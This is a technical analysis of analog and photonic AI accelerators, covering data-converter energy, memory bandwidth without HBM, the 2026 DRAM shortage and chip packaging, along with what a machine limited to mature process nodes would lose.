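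So far these are targets. Harold reports in *Neurophos* that the company has demonstrated key parts of the core in silicon and aims to reach data centres around 2028. The targets also vary between sources. Peddie's *Neurophos CIM promises super high performance at a fraction of the power* gives 470,000 TOPS at 4-bit precision for 1 to 2 kilowatts, while the server rating in xpu.pub's *Neurophos Tulkas T100 Server* (2026) works out to 250,000 TOPS per module. The planned design includes 768 gigabytes of HBM, so the system would still depend on one of the scarce inputs even if the optical core succeeded.

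### Energy, precision and cost

Low density would matter less if photonic chips used much less energy, but simulations give conflicting results on whether they do. Zhu and colleagues simulated a photonic crossbar at 8-bit precision and found it more energy-efficient than the B200, which delivers about 4.5 TOPS per watt. Zhu also helped develop that crossbar design. Morison and colleagues, who studied a different design and modelled its noise in more detail, get only 0.025 TOPS per watt at 8 bits. Their best design reaches 3.9 at 2 bits and 1.4 at 4 bits, excluding memory and cooling. Envise's 0.8 TOPS per watt lies between the two results and is the only one of the three measured on a working machine.

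Older production lines compare better on cost. A finished 300 mm wafer costs roughly $3,000 at 28 nm, $10,000 at 7 nm and over $15,000 at 5 nm. If a photonic wafer costs as much as a 28 nm one, Envise's optical dies still cost about five times as much per operation as an A100 die and roughly ten times as much as an H100 die. The proposed 512 × 512 version would be slightly cheaper per operation than the A100, but only if its control chips cost very little.

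## The digital logic and data converters that analog and optical cores need

Analog and optical cores only multiply and add. Digital circuits have to store the numbers, convert them into voltages, read the results and run the rest of the neural network. A core made on an old production line can therefore still depend on newer chips around it, which may use most of the system's power.

### The path of one matrix multiplication

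Suppose a network layer multiplies a list of 128 numbers by a 128 × 128 matrix whose weights the core already holds. Digital logic first fetches the 128 inputs from SRAM, scales them to fit the core's range and rounds them to perhaps 8 bits. On each row, a digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns one input into a voltage, which either feeds a memory array or drives an optical modulator. The core multiplies the inputs by the weights and outputs each column's sum as a small current, which an amplifier turns into a voltage that an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) can measure. Finally, digital logic reverses the scaling, adds the results from other pieces of the matrix if the matrix was too big for one core, and writes the answer to SRAM.

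Other operations are entirely digital. The core can't apply nonlinear functions, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Normalization, which rescales a layer's values by their average and spread, is sensitive to both very small and very large values. *Adaptive Block Floating-Point for Analog Deep Learning Hardware* (Basumallik, Bunandar and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends doing it in digital floating-point arithmetic.

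Attention, the part of a transformer that weighs each token against the others, is computed at least partly in digital logic. It uses exponentials to turn scores into proportions, and it multiplies freshly computed matrices, which rules out cores that load their weights slowly.

Digital circuits also schedule the core's work by cutting large matrices into pieces that fit, and they correct for imperfect devices. Lightelligence's PACE, for example, uses lookup tables to find the DAC setting that represents each number, according to Liu and colleagues.

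### What each conversion costs

The energy of one multiplication and addition in such a machine is roughly

E ≈ E_core + E_ADC / n + E_DAC / m

where n is the number of products the core adds up before the ADC reads the sum, and m is the number of multiplications that share one DAC output. With a 128 × 128 core, both are 128. If a conversion takes 1 picojoule (pJ), the ADC and the DAC each add 1/128 pJ, or about 8 femtojoules (fJ), to every multiplication.

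By comparison, an 8-bit digital multiplier at 28 nm uses about 270 fJ, according to the energy model in *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026). On paper, the analog machine uses much less energy, but only if its core is large. With nine inputs and three outputs, the same converters would add 440 fJ per multiplication, more than the digital multiplier uses.

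The core itself can also use more energy than the conversions. Lightmatter's Envise makes 500 million passes a second and draws 78 W. At 1 pJ per conversion, its input and output converters would use only about 0.5 W of that. Even at 10 pJ, most of the power would go elsewhere, presumably to the weighting circuits, the circuits that stabilize the optics, and moving data.

An ADC's energy use rises steeply with its precision. An ADC holds the voltage on a small capacitor while measuring it, and the random thermal motion of electrons disturbs that voltage. Adding one bit of precision means halving this noise, which takes a capacitor four times as large and four times the energy to charge it. At lower precision, thermal noise matters less, and the usual rule of thumb is that each added bit doubles the energy.

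The formula that Rojkov and colleagues use rises more gently at first:

E_ADC = (k₁ × N + k₂ × 4^N) × V²

N is the effective number of bits and V is the supply voltage. At 28 nm and 0.9 volts, k₁ is 100 femtofarads and k₂ is 1 attofarad, which gives the values below.

| Effective bits | Energy per conversion | Increase over one bit fewer | ADC energy per multiplication, 128 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
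| 8 | 0.70 pJ | 1.2 times | 5 fJ |
| 9 | 0.94 pJ | 1.3 times | 7 fJ |
| 10 | 1.7 pJ | 1.8 times | 13 fJ |
| 11 | 4.3 pJ | 2.6 times | 34 fJ |
| 12 | 15 pJ | 3.4 times | 114 fJ |

At 13 bits, the ADC would add about 430 fJ to each multiplication, and the analog machine would lose its advantage over the digital multiplier.

These figures are optimistic because the formula follows the best published converters, and very fast converters usually need more energy. *Green Light* (2026), a study of photonic transformer accelerators, lists an ADC that draws 2.55 mW at 1 GS/s (a billion samples a second), or 2.55 pJ per conversion. *MDTransformer* (Serunjogi, Putra and colleagues, 2026) lists a 6-bit ADC that draws 410 mW at 12.8 GS/s, or 32 pJ per conversion.

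### Getting by with a coarse ADC

A sum of many products needs far more bits than its inputs. Basumallik and colleagues, who all worked at Lightmatter, give the number as approximately

b_W + b_X + log₂ n − 1

where b_W and b_X are the bits in each weight and input. With 8-bit numbers and 128 terms, this comes to 22 bits. No fast ADC can deliver that, so the machine has to throw most of the bits away and choose carefully which ones to keep.

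Lightmatter's Envise used adaptive block floating point, a method that combines shared scale factors with amplification. The method divides each block of numbers by its largest absolute value, which serves as the block's scale factor. The block (0.02, −0.01, 0.005) becomes (1, −0.5, 0.25) with a scale of 0.02, so even a block of small numbers uses the core's whole range. After the core's output is converted to digital form, digital logic multiplies it by the scales of the input block and the weight block.

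The amplification, or analog gain, makes better use of the ADC's range. A sum of 128 products reaches its maximum only if every product is as large as possible and has the same sign. In practice the products partly cancel, so without gain the ADC's top bits would nearly always go unused. Each doubling of the gain gives up one of those top bits and captures one more at the bottom. The ADC clips sums that are too large to its limit.

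Basumallik and colleagues simulated this with BERT-Large, a language model that scored 93.15 on a question-answering test with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. With 128 terms per sum, 8-bit converters and no gain, its score fell to 5.37. A gain of 16 raised it to 93.12. With eight terms per sum, the model scored 93.15 without gain but 9.14 with a gain of 8, because too many sums hit the limit. The right gain therefore depends on the size of the core and on the network.

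The method saves less energy than the drop in bits suggests. For the image classifier ResNet-50, Basumallik and colleagues compared their 8-bit ADC with an earlier design that needed 12.5 bits. By the doubling rule, removing those 4.5 bits cuts the ADC's energy by a factor of about 23, but they estimate that a gain of 8 takes eight times the energy, which leaves a net reduction of about 2.8 times. Real hardware may also be noisier than the simulation. If heise's low figure for Envise on answering questions is right, Envise fell far short of the simulated result for BERT.

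TeMPO, a photonic design described in *Democratizing Electronic-Photonic AI Systems* (Zhou, Yin and Gu, 2026), takes fewer readings by collecting charge on a capacitor for about 60 cycles before the ADC reads it. This makes n in the cost formula 60 times larger. It also adds about six bits to the full sum, so the machine must discard even more of them. The same group's SCATTER design replaces part of each DAC with optics. A modulator can do this if it has several segments, each twice as long as the last, and each bit of the number switches one segment.

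A third approach uses digital logic for the signals that low-resolution converters can't handle. In *Hybrid Photonic-digital Accelerator for Attention Mechanism*, Li, Chen and Mitra (2025) tested a BERT-based model and found that replacing 8-bit ADCs with 4-bit ones reduced accuracy by more than 20%, although over 85% of the signals fitted within 4 bits. Their design, HyAtten, detects the signals that don't fit and processes them in a digital circuit instead. But a circuit that can do 15% of the work of a fast optical core is itself a substantial accelerator, so HyAtten's allocation of less than 1% of its power to the digital die looks optimistic.

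Rojkov and colleagues let every cell of an analog array adjust its own scale. This lowers the required ADC resolution by at least 1.5 bits, and by more than 6 for data with rare, very large values, which are common in language models, but the cells then need extra adders and decoders. At 28 nm, the most fine-grained version is worthwhile only for inputs with at least 6 bits of precision, though the researchers expect a newer node to lower that threshold. Relaxing the ADC requirement can therefore make the logic process matter more.

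### Where the power and area go

In ISAAC, an influential 2016 design for running neural networks on memristor arrays, the analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) already took 58% of each tile's power and 31% of its area, as modelled at 32 nm. Each ADC read the sum of 128 products, but ISAAC fed its 16-bit inputs in one bit at a time and spread each 16-bit weight over eight cells. A full sum therefore took 16 × 8 = 128 readings, or one for every multiplication, which cancelled the benefit of reading 128 products at once.

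*LightMat-HP* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in optical computing. Its small prototype, built from commercial modulators and an AMD converter board, multiplied 7-bit numbers with an average error of 16%. The board had 14-bit DACs and 12-bit ADCs, so the error came mostly from noise and distortion, which higher-resolution converters would not have fixed. Gong and colleagues split each 10-bit number into two 5-bit halves, multiply the halves separately, and do all the adding digitally to keep the noise from building up. Adding digitally makes n equal to 1 in the cost formula, and each full multiplication needs four ADC readings.

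They then modelled a larger machine with 400 optical multipliers and converters running at 97 GS/s. It uses 170 W, of which DACs take 31%, ADCs 19%, digital logic 22% and the laser 12%.

The table compares the converters' share in several designs. All the figures come from models or simulations. Lightening-Transformer is an earlier photonic accelerator that Li and colleagues set out to improve.

| Design | Converters' share of power | Converters' share of area |
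|---|---|---|
| ISAAC, one tile, ADCs only | 58% | 31% |
| LightMat-HP | 50% | 56% |
| Lightening-Transformer | – | More than 50%, with light-to-electric conversion |
| HyAtten, one photonic die | 46% | 20% |
| Free-space classifier | 9% | – |

The last row comes from *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026), which describes an optical system for recognizing spoken letters. Its ADCs need little power because there are only 26, one for each letter. The DAC figure is harder to believe. The paper uses the doubling rule to scale the energy of a 14-bit DAC down to 4 bits, and gets 17 fJ per sample. The 4-bit DAC in *Green Light* needs about 3.6 pJ, roughly 200 times as much. With that DAC, the system's 617 inputs would draw 11 W, more than the 9 W projected for the whole system.

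Optical cores still depend on electronics even when their optics and converters use less area and power. Serunjogi and colleagues designed a 4-bit photonic accelerator with smaller modulators and a single laser wavelength, and on-chip memory then became the largest part of its area and power.

### The Heidelberg processor

The most complete recent example of a working optical core and its electronics is a processor from a team led by Heidelberg University (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026, *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*). Its optical chip, made on imec's iSiPP50G line, has nine inputs and three outputs. A separate light source supplies several evenly spaced wavelengths, one for each input in use. Electro-absorption modulators set the inputs and the weights, and a light detector at each output adds up the products.

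The system fits in a standard 19-inch rack unit, and most of it is electronics. An AMD RFSoC, a chip that combines ordinary processor cores, reconfigurable logic and fast converters, prepares the data and runs the optical chip. Its DACs run at 4 GS/s and its ADCs at 2 GS/s. Each input value takes four DAC samples and two ADC samples, which lets the team represent negative numbers and leaves an effective rate of 1 billion inputs a second. Slower DACs on separate boards set the weights, and reloading them all takes 62 milliseconds, long enough to process 62 million inputs.

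A single pass had an average error of about 19%. Averaging four passes reduced it to 11%, but further averaging couldn't reduce it much below 3%, mainly because the weights were slightly inaccurate. With four passes, the processor recognized 98.1% of handwritten digits and 72% of 400 CIFAR-10 images. Moving only the last layer of the CIFAR-10 network to digital hardware raised its accuracy by 6 percentage points. The optics performed 97.5% of the computation for the digits and 99% for CIFAR-10.

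That 99% used very little of the energy. Meyer and colleagues say the DACs, ADCs and amplifiers dominate energy use. They project 2.5 W for 27 billion multiplications a second, or 0.022 TOPS per watt, about one-seventieth of the rated efficiency of Nvidia's A100.

A larger core would be more efficient, because an n × n core does n² multiplications with only about 2n fast converters. If power grew in proportion to the number of inputs and outputs, a 128 × 128 version would draw about 53 W and reach 0.6 TOPS per watt, still less than half the A100's figure. That estimate excludes the stronger laser the core would need. Converters designed for the job could be more efficient than the RFSoC's, which are far more precise than such a noisy core can use.

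The optical chip comes from a mature line, but TSMC makes the RFSoC family on a 16 nm process. Like the process used for Envise's control dies, that process is too new to count as mature but doesn't use EUV.

### What a machine held to 28 nm would lose

**Converters** would lose the least from using older nodes. Above about 10 bits, thermal noise sets the size of the capacitor regardless of node. At lower precision, smaller transistors save energy and allow higher speeds, but converters on older nodes can still be fast. Meyer and colleagues cite a 10-bit ADC at 28 nm that runs at 10 GS/s, and in 2014 IBM presented an 8-bit ADC at 32 nm that reached 90 GS/s. The IBM converter drew 667 mW, though, about eight times what LightMat-HP allows for each of its ADCs.

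A Chinese firm may find it harder to buy fast converters abroad than to make them. US export rules control 8-bit ADCs above 1.3 GS/s and 14-bit ADCs above 0.25 GS/s. The 14-bit ADCs on the Heidelberg board ran at eight times the 14-bit limit. The rules don't stop a Chinese firm from designing its own converters and having them made in China.

SRAM would take up much more room at 28 nm than at 7 nm. TSMC's smallest standard SRAM cell shrank from 0.127 square micrometres at 28 nm to 0.027 at 7 nm, but only to 0.021 at 5 nm, so most of the shrinkage came before EUV was necessary. LightMat-HP has 41 megabytes of SRAM, which covers 16 mm² at 7 nm and would need about 75 mm² at 28 nm.

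Moving from 7 nm back to 28 nm would harm digital logic most. Multiplying TSMC's figures for its steps from 28 nm to 16, 10 and 7 nm gives roughly a sixfold reduction in power at the same speed, and a similar gain in density. In LightMat-HP, the logic, SRAM and control circuits use 55 W of the system's 170 W at 7 nm. At 28 nm they would use about 330 W, raising the system's total to about 450 W, or 2.6 times as much, even if the converters stayed the same. The system's area would grow by about 40%.

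An all-digital chip would need about six times the power after the same move. A country that couldn't make chips finer than 28 nm would therefore have more reason to build analog and optical machines than one with newer fabs. China isn't in that position because its foundries have a 7 nm process, which they could use for the digital half of a hybrid machine or for an ordinary accelerator.

LightMat-HP suggests that the ordinary accelerator would be a better use of those wafers. Gong and colleagues calculate that LightMat-HP, with its electronics at 7 nm, would be only about as energy-efficient on a large matrix multiplication as Nvidia's RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card from 2021. Samsung made that card's 276 mm² processor on an 8 nm process without EUV. LightMat-HP's electronics would cover about 760 mm², including 660 mm² of converters, before counting the optics or the external memory.

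## Whether these machines can do without high-bandwidth memory

Memory can limit even a core with good converters and fast logic. When a language model writes text, the processor reads the model's weights and the key-value (KV) cache for every new token. The weights are the same for every token and every user. The KV cache is a record of the text so far, so it grows with each token, and every user has a separate one.

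For each token, an attention layer computes three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the results into proportions, and adds up the earlier values in those proportions. Old keys and values never change, so the system saves them in the cache instead of recomputing them, but it has to read all of them back for each new token.

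### How much bandwidth a language model needs

A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes (GB). To write 50 tokens a second for one user, the processor has to read the whole model 50 times a second, which takes 3.5 terabytes a second (TB/s). If it serves several users at once, it can read the weights once and use them for everyone, but it still has to read each user's cache separately. The required bandwidth is therefore

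B = r × (W + u × K)

where r is the number of tokens a second for each user, W is the size of the weights, u is the number of users and K is the size of one user's cache.

For each token, Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights stores a key and a value in each of its 80 layers. Each key and each value consists of eight lists of 128 numbers, so the model stores 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers per token. At one byte per number, K is 1.3 GB for a text of 8,192 tokens and 21 GB for one of 131,072 tokens. The table assumes 50 tokens a second for each user.

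| Users | Tokens in each text | Weights | All caches | Bandwidth | Data read per token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 70 GB | 1.3 GB | 3.6 TB/s | 71 GB |
| 32 | 8,192 | 70 GB | 43 GB | 5.6 TB/s | 3.5 GB |
| 1 | 131,072 | 70 GB | 21 GB | 4.6 TB/s | 91 GB |
| 32 | 131,072 | 70 GB | 687 GB | 38 TB/s | 24 GB |

Serving 32 users together (batching) cuts the data read per token 20-fold for the short texts but only 4-fold for the long ones. Texts are also getting longer. The longest text that leading models accept grew from about 10,000 tokens in 2023 to over 10 million in 2026, according to *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In Llama 3's format, a cache of 10 million tokens would take 1.6 terabytes.

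Designers can compress the cache, or replace it with a fixed-size memory, as in the small model that ran on Intel's Loihi 2. But transformers still train more stably at large scale than Mamba, a well-known alternative, as Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025) note in *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*.

The next table compares HBM with LPDDR, the DRAM in phones, and SRAM. The LPDDR figures are for the larger card in EnCharge AI's *EN100*. The SRAM figures are for NorthPole, a digital AI chip from IBM, and come from *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025).

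| Memory | Bandwidth | Capacity | Units needed for 3.5 TB/s | Units needed to hold 70 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM3E stack | 1.2 TB/s | 36 GB | 3 | 2 |
| LPDDR on one EN100 card | 0.27 TB/s | 128 GB | 13 | 1 |
| SRAM on one NorthPole chip | 13 TB/s | 0.19 GB | 1 | 365 |

LPDDR holds a lot of data but is slow, while SRAM is very fast but holds very little. A machine without HBM therefore needs many more chips or runs more slowly.

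Mixture-of-experts models make LPDDR more attractive because they use only some of their weights for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion. At 4 bits per weight, those take up about 2.6 GB, so one EN100 card's LPDDR could in principle deliver them fast enough to generate about 100 tokens a second for a single user. The saving shrinks with many users because their tokens need different weights.

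### Photonic cores have to keep reloading

Lightmatter's Envise holds 65,536 weights at a time, less than a millionth of a 70-billion-weight model, and makes 500 million passes a second. With a single user, every pass needs new weights. At one byte per weight, keeping the cores busy would take 33 TB/s of memory bandwidth, about what 27 stacks of HBM3E supply.

With 32 users, each set of weights would serve 32 passes, and about 1 TB/s would be enough for the weights. GPUs rely on batching for the same reason. But Envise needs so little bandwidth only because it is slow. Even at full speed, it would generate about 470 tokens a second in total, or 15 per user. A photonic core as fast as an H100 would need about 30 times the bandwidth.

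Storing the whole model in optical devices isn't practical either. At about 500 square micrometres each, 70 billion phase-change cells would cover 35 square metres, or about 500 wafers of 300 mm. Zhu and colleagues describe putting a capacitor beside each microring to hold its voltage. This lets many rings share a DAC, but the capacitors store only the weights in use.

Lightmatter says that a scalable, DRAM-like memory "remains a significant and unresolved challenge without clear practical solutions", and that memory access and data movement now use at least as much energy and time as computation. If they use half the energy, a photonic core that used none would only halve the total. Lightmatter has a commercial reason to emphasize this, since it now concentrates on optical links between chips, but the arithmetic above supports it.

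Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found in simulations that converting signals used more energy than moving data. However, the layer they simulated had only about half a million weights, few enough to stay in on-chip memory. In a large language model, moving data would probably take a larger share of the energy.

Designers of photonic accelerators often assume that HBM is available. Li and colleagues keep all of HyAtten's queries, keys and values in off-chip HBM, which they model at 1 TB/s, and write the results back to it. The accelerator has only 2 megabytes of shared SRAM on its photonic side. Neurophos also plans to use HBM.

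### What analog arrays save

Weights stay in place in an analog array, so a machine that holds the whole model has no weight traffic. Holding 70 billion weights takes between 880 and 44,500 chips, depending on the chip, existing or planned. The chips only have to pass intermediate results to one another. For Llama 3, that is 8,192 numbers per layer for each token, or about 33 megabytes a second at 50 tokens a second. This is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the weight traffic it replaces.

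The KV cache is much harder than the weights to store in non-volatile cells, which keep their values without power. The machine programs an ordinary layer's weights once and then only reads them, but attention requires it to program new values while the model runs, as *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* explains. Leroux and colleagues consider non-volatile cells too slow, too power-hungry and too short-lived for this.

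How long an array lasts under constant rewriting depends on its memory cells. Suppose an array holds the latest 1,024 tokens and writes each new one over the oldest. At 50 tokens a second, each cell is rewritten about every 20 seconds. Microchip's analog flash cell, rated for 100,000 cycles, would reach its limit in 24 days. A phase-change cell good for 1 million rewrites would last eight months, and one good for 100 million would last 65 years. Endurance therefore rules out flash but not necessarily phase-change memory. Writing values accurately is a separate problem, since NeuRRAM's cells needed an average of 8.5 pulses to reach their targets.

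### Designs for analog attention

Leroux and colleagues propose storing the cache in gain cells. Each cell stores a number as charge on a capacitor, and a separate transistor turns the stored voltage into a current. Unlike in DRAM, reading a cell therefore doesn't destroy its contents. Writing takes only 10 nanoseconds. One array compares the query with the stored keys, and its output goes directly to a second array, which holds the values.

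Passing the signal on in analog form avoids converting it to digital. Ulmann and colleagues explain that the number of attention scores grows with the length of the text, so converting every score can cancel the savings from the analog arrays. The usual way of turning scores into proportions is also awkward in hardware because it needs a sum over all the tokens. Leroux and colleagues replaced it with a simpler function that treats each score separately.

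The circuits were simulated on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. After retraining, the model averaged 41.8% on six language tests, compared with 43.0% for the original. Attention was estimated to use 70,000 times less energy than on an H100 and run 100 times faster. Much of that gap probably comes from the GPU's inefficiency at processing a single token with such a small model. The estimate covers only attention, and digital control circuits account for about two-thirds of the energy the new circuits would still use.

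The bigger problem is that the cells' charge leaks away, with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. In the simulation, GPT-2 took less than a microsecond to produce a token, so the charge barely faded. At 50 tokens a second, a cell would lose 98% of its value before the next token. Gain cells made with oxide transistors can hold their charge for several seconds, but 1,024 tokens take 20 seconds at that speed, so they would need refreshing too. Leroux and colleagues point out that some fading may be harmless, because some language models are designed to give older tokens less weight.

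Gain cells also take up a lot of silicon. The layout for one attention head covers 0.5 mm² and stores 131,072 numbers. At that density, the cache for one Llama 3 user with 8,192 tokens would cover about 5,100 mm², about the area of six of the largest chips a standard lithography machine can print. Smaller cells or stacked layers would reduce this area.

*FCDC* (Abouagor, 2026) proposes building the cache from ferroelectric capacitors, which keep their values without power and so don't need refreshing. In simulation, using them throughout the 32-billion-weight model Qwen3-32B raised its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, by only 2.6%. The cells are tiny, but converters and drivers take up over 99.9% of each tile, so the cache would need roughly as much silicon as it does with gain cells. The projected energy use is 1.4 to 4.7 times lower than that of a well-run GPU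 service. However, Abouagor has not built the device and takes its assumed endurance from a different kind of ferroelectric cell.

Noise damages the cache more than these results suggest, according to Feng and colleagues, who based their noise model on measurements of hundreds of analog chips. Across nine language models, putting the cache on analog arrays raised the average perplexity from 11.06 to 33.91. The first few tokens and the most recent ones were the most sensitive to noise. Keeping 128 of these tokens in digital SRAM lowered the average to 11.95.

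That result makes a mostly analog cache look plausible, at least for the tested working set of about 2,560 tokens. But the design avoids HBM in only one of its two modes. The other mode keeps a complete digital copy of the cache in HBM.

*Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) proposes memristors that lose their values within milliseconds, so that the cache erases itself. The proposal is entirely theoretical, and at ordinary writing speeds the memristors would have the same problem as the leakiest gain cells.

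### Machines that already avoid HBM

The best evidence that a language model can run without HBM comes from digital chips. GlobalFoundries makes one of them, NorthPole, in a 12 nm process without EUV. The 800 mm² chip has 224 megabytes of SRAM, 192 of them spread among its 256 cores. DeBole and colleagues keep the model's weights and cache on the chips and pass only small intermediate results between chips.

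The table also includes two digital competitors. Groq's first chip has 230 MB of SRAM, and d-Matrix's Corsair card has 2 GB of SRAM and 256 GB of LPDDR. The EN100 speed is an upper limit calculated from the chip's bandwidth, assuming 4-bit weights, and the Corsair speed is d-Matrix's claim.

| System | Process | Model size | Hardware | Speed for each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole | GlobalFoundries 12 nm | 3 billion | 16 cards | Over 1,000 tokens/s |
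| NorthPole | GlobalFoundries 12 nm | 8 billion | 84 cards | 360 tokens/s |
| Groq, first chip | GlobalFoundries 14 nm | 70 billion | 576 chips | About 300 tokens/s |
| d-Matrix Corsair | TSMC 6 nm | 70 billion | One rack | 500 tokens/s |
| EnCharge EN100, larger card | 16 nm | 70 billion | 1 card | At most 8 tokens/s |

Of these, only Corsair uses EUV, for a few layers of its 6 nm chips. None of the processes counts as mature.

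NorthPole is fast, but the cache limits how many people can use it at once. The 84 cards serve 28 users with texts of 2,048 tokens, or 14 users with texts of 4,096. The caches for 28 users take up about 4.7 GB, more than the 4 GB of weights. DeBole and colleagues split the model into a chain of 81 stages. Each user's text occupies one stage at a time while the model generates it, so with 28 users about two-thirds of the stages are idle at any moment.

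The H100's HBM delivers 3.35 TB/s, so it could read those weights and all 28 caches in 2.6 milliseconds. NorthPole takes 2.8 milliseconds per token, so on bandwidth alone one H100 could match the 84 cards, although software overhead would make a real one slower. The NorthPole machine avoids HBM and EUV, but it needs more chips than fit on a 300 mm wafer to do roughly the work of one GPU. It drew 10 kilowatts, while an H100 is rated at 700 watts.

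DeBole and colleagues say that a rack of 288 cards can hold one model with 70 billion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights would leave at most 20 GB of the rack's memory for caches. That is enough for about 120,000 tokens in Llama 3's format, which a single long document could fill.

The EN100 is the only machine in the table that computes in analog, and it makes the opposite compromise. Its smaller card has 32 GB of LPDDR at 68 GB/s, so it could generate at most 17 tokens a second with an 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits, using well under 1% of its 200 TOPS. The analog core is more useful for processing a long prompt, because each weight read from memory can be used for many tokens. EnCharge AI is aiming at laptops and workstations, where 17 tokens a second may be enough for one person, but a data centre would need far more bandwidth.

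Running a language model doesn't require HBM. But the fast machines without HBM use digital SRAM chips, which a country with 14 nm or 7 nm production could make without any photonic or analog technology.

### Training needs much more memory

Training needs memory for several extra numbers per weight. The common Adam method typically takes 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages. For 70 billion weights, this is 1.12 terabytes, 16 times as much as running the model at 8 bits. Training also must save each layer's intermediate results until it has calculated the gradients.

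NorthPole chips can't train models, and even if they could, holding 1.12 terabytes in SRAM would take about 5,800 of them. Bandwidth is less of a problem in training because thousands of tokens can share each read of the weights. But every training step changes the weights, so an analog machine loses the benefit of leaving them in place, and rewriting them wears its cells.

Machines that run models without HBM have still depended on it to prepare those models. IBM needed up to two weeks on eight H100 GPUs, which use HBM, to adapt the 8-billion-weight model to NorthPole's low precision, and this was only fine-tuning an existing model.

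### The DRAM shortage of 2026

Ordinary DRAM is a less attractive substitute for HBM than it was a year ago. In the third quarter of 2026, worldwide DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers*. The average price must have risen to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier.

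By June the shortage had spread from HBM and premium DRAM to nearly every type of memory, as Han reported in *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (2026). The research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise another 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). In October, industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for the next two to three quarters, according to Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026).

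Designs that use LPDDR can't easily avoid the memory shortage. Memory makers are moving capacity from phones to servers, which keeps mobile DRAM in short supply even though phone production is falling, according to 蘇 (2026) in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*. GDDR, the memory on graphics cards, is scarce for similar reasons. The larger EN100 card is especially vulnerable to shortages because it carries about three times as much DRAM per TOPS as an H100.

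The shortage makes SRAM-only machines relatively more attractive, because they store the whole model on logic chips. Their host computers still need some DRAM. IBM put 1 terabyte in each NorthPole server, so the six servers running the 8-billion-weight model had 6 terabytes, although they could presumably work with much less.

China could build LPDDR machines with ordinary DRAM from CXMT despite US restrictions on HBM. Bonding that DRAM onto 14 nm logic could supply some of the missing bandwidth, but each machine would still need as much DRAM.

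## Advanced packaging in the systems built so far

Photonic processors depend on packaging because their optical and electronic dies usually come from separate production lines and have to be joined with thousands of connections. Digital chips can use packaging to replace HBM by putting ordinary DRAM directly on the processor. If only a few companies could do either job, owning plenty of old lithography machines would not be enough to build these systems.

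### Four ways to join dies

In **flip-chip bonding**, the assembler turns a die face down so that solder bumps on its surface meet matching pads on another die or on the package's base, then melts the solder. The bumps can cover the die's whole face, whereas older packages mostly use thin wires that run from its edges.

An **interposer** is a thin slab of fine wiring that carries a processor and its HBM side by side. The dies sit on it on small solder bumps called microbumps. According to Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*, a stack of HBM4 has 2,048 data lines and sits less than a tenth of a millimetre from the processor.

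A **through-silicon via (TSV)** is a copper-filled hole that carries signals and power through a thinned die to another die above or below it. HBM4 uses these vias to connect up to 16 memory dies in a stack less than 0.8 mm high.

**Hybrid bonding** joins copper pads directly, without solder. The factory polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat and presses them together so that the insulating glass sticks. Heat then makes the copper pads expand and fuse. One speck of dust can ruin many connections, so hybrid bonding requires much cleaner conditions than soldering.

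| Method | Typical spacing of connections | Connections per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-chip with ordinary bumps | 100–150 µm | 44–100 |
| Microbumps on an interposer | 35–55 µm | 330–820 |
| Through-silicon vias | 20–50 µm | 400–2,500 |
| Hybrid bonding | 1–10 µm | 10,000–1 million |

Researchers have placed connections much closer together than those in the last row. Imec has bonded wafers with connections 0.25 µm apart, according to the VLSI Symposium's *VLSI2025 Technical Tip Sheet Simplified Chinese* (2025). That spacing allows 16 million connections per square millimetre.

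### Why the optics and electronics have to be so close

A wire has a capacitance of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, and the driver circuit must charge it whenever the signal changes. Charging a 10 mm wire to 1 volt takes about 1.5 picojoules, twice what the best 8-bit ADCs use for a conversion. A solder bump between two stacked dies has perhaps a fiftieth of that wire's capacitance. Light detectors also benefit from short connections, because their currents are tiny and a long wire would slow the signal and add noise.

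In most designs each weight needs its own control voltage, so a 128 × 128 core needs 16,384 connections. Wires spaced 60 µm apart around the edge of a 15 mm square die would provide only 1,000. Bumps spaced 110 µm apart across its face would provide about 18,600, which is just enough.

Most optical devices are too large to need denser connections, but shrinking them would make the packaging harder. A fast Mach–Zehnder modulator covers about 40,000 µm², so one bump every 200 µm is enough. A microring would need one every 30 µm, which is slightly closer than microbumps allow. Neurophos's proposed modulators are only 5 µm wide and would need hybrid bonding, unless the company put the control circuits on the same die.

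### What the published processors used

Lightelligence's PACE uses flip-chip bonding to join its optical die to its 28 nm control die. Liu and colleagues say the bonding put the signal sources within micrometres of the photonic parts and kept unwanted capacitance low. Lightmatter's Envise stacks its photonic cores with its 12 nm control dies.

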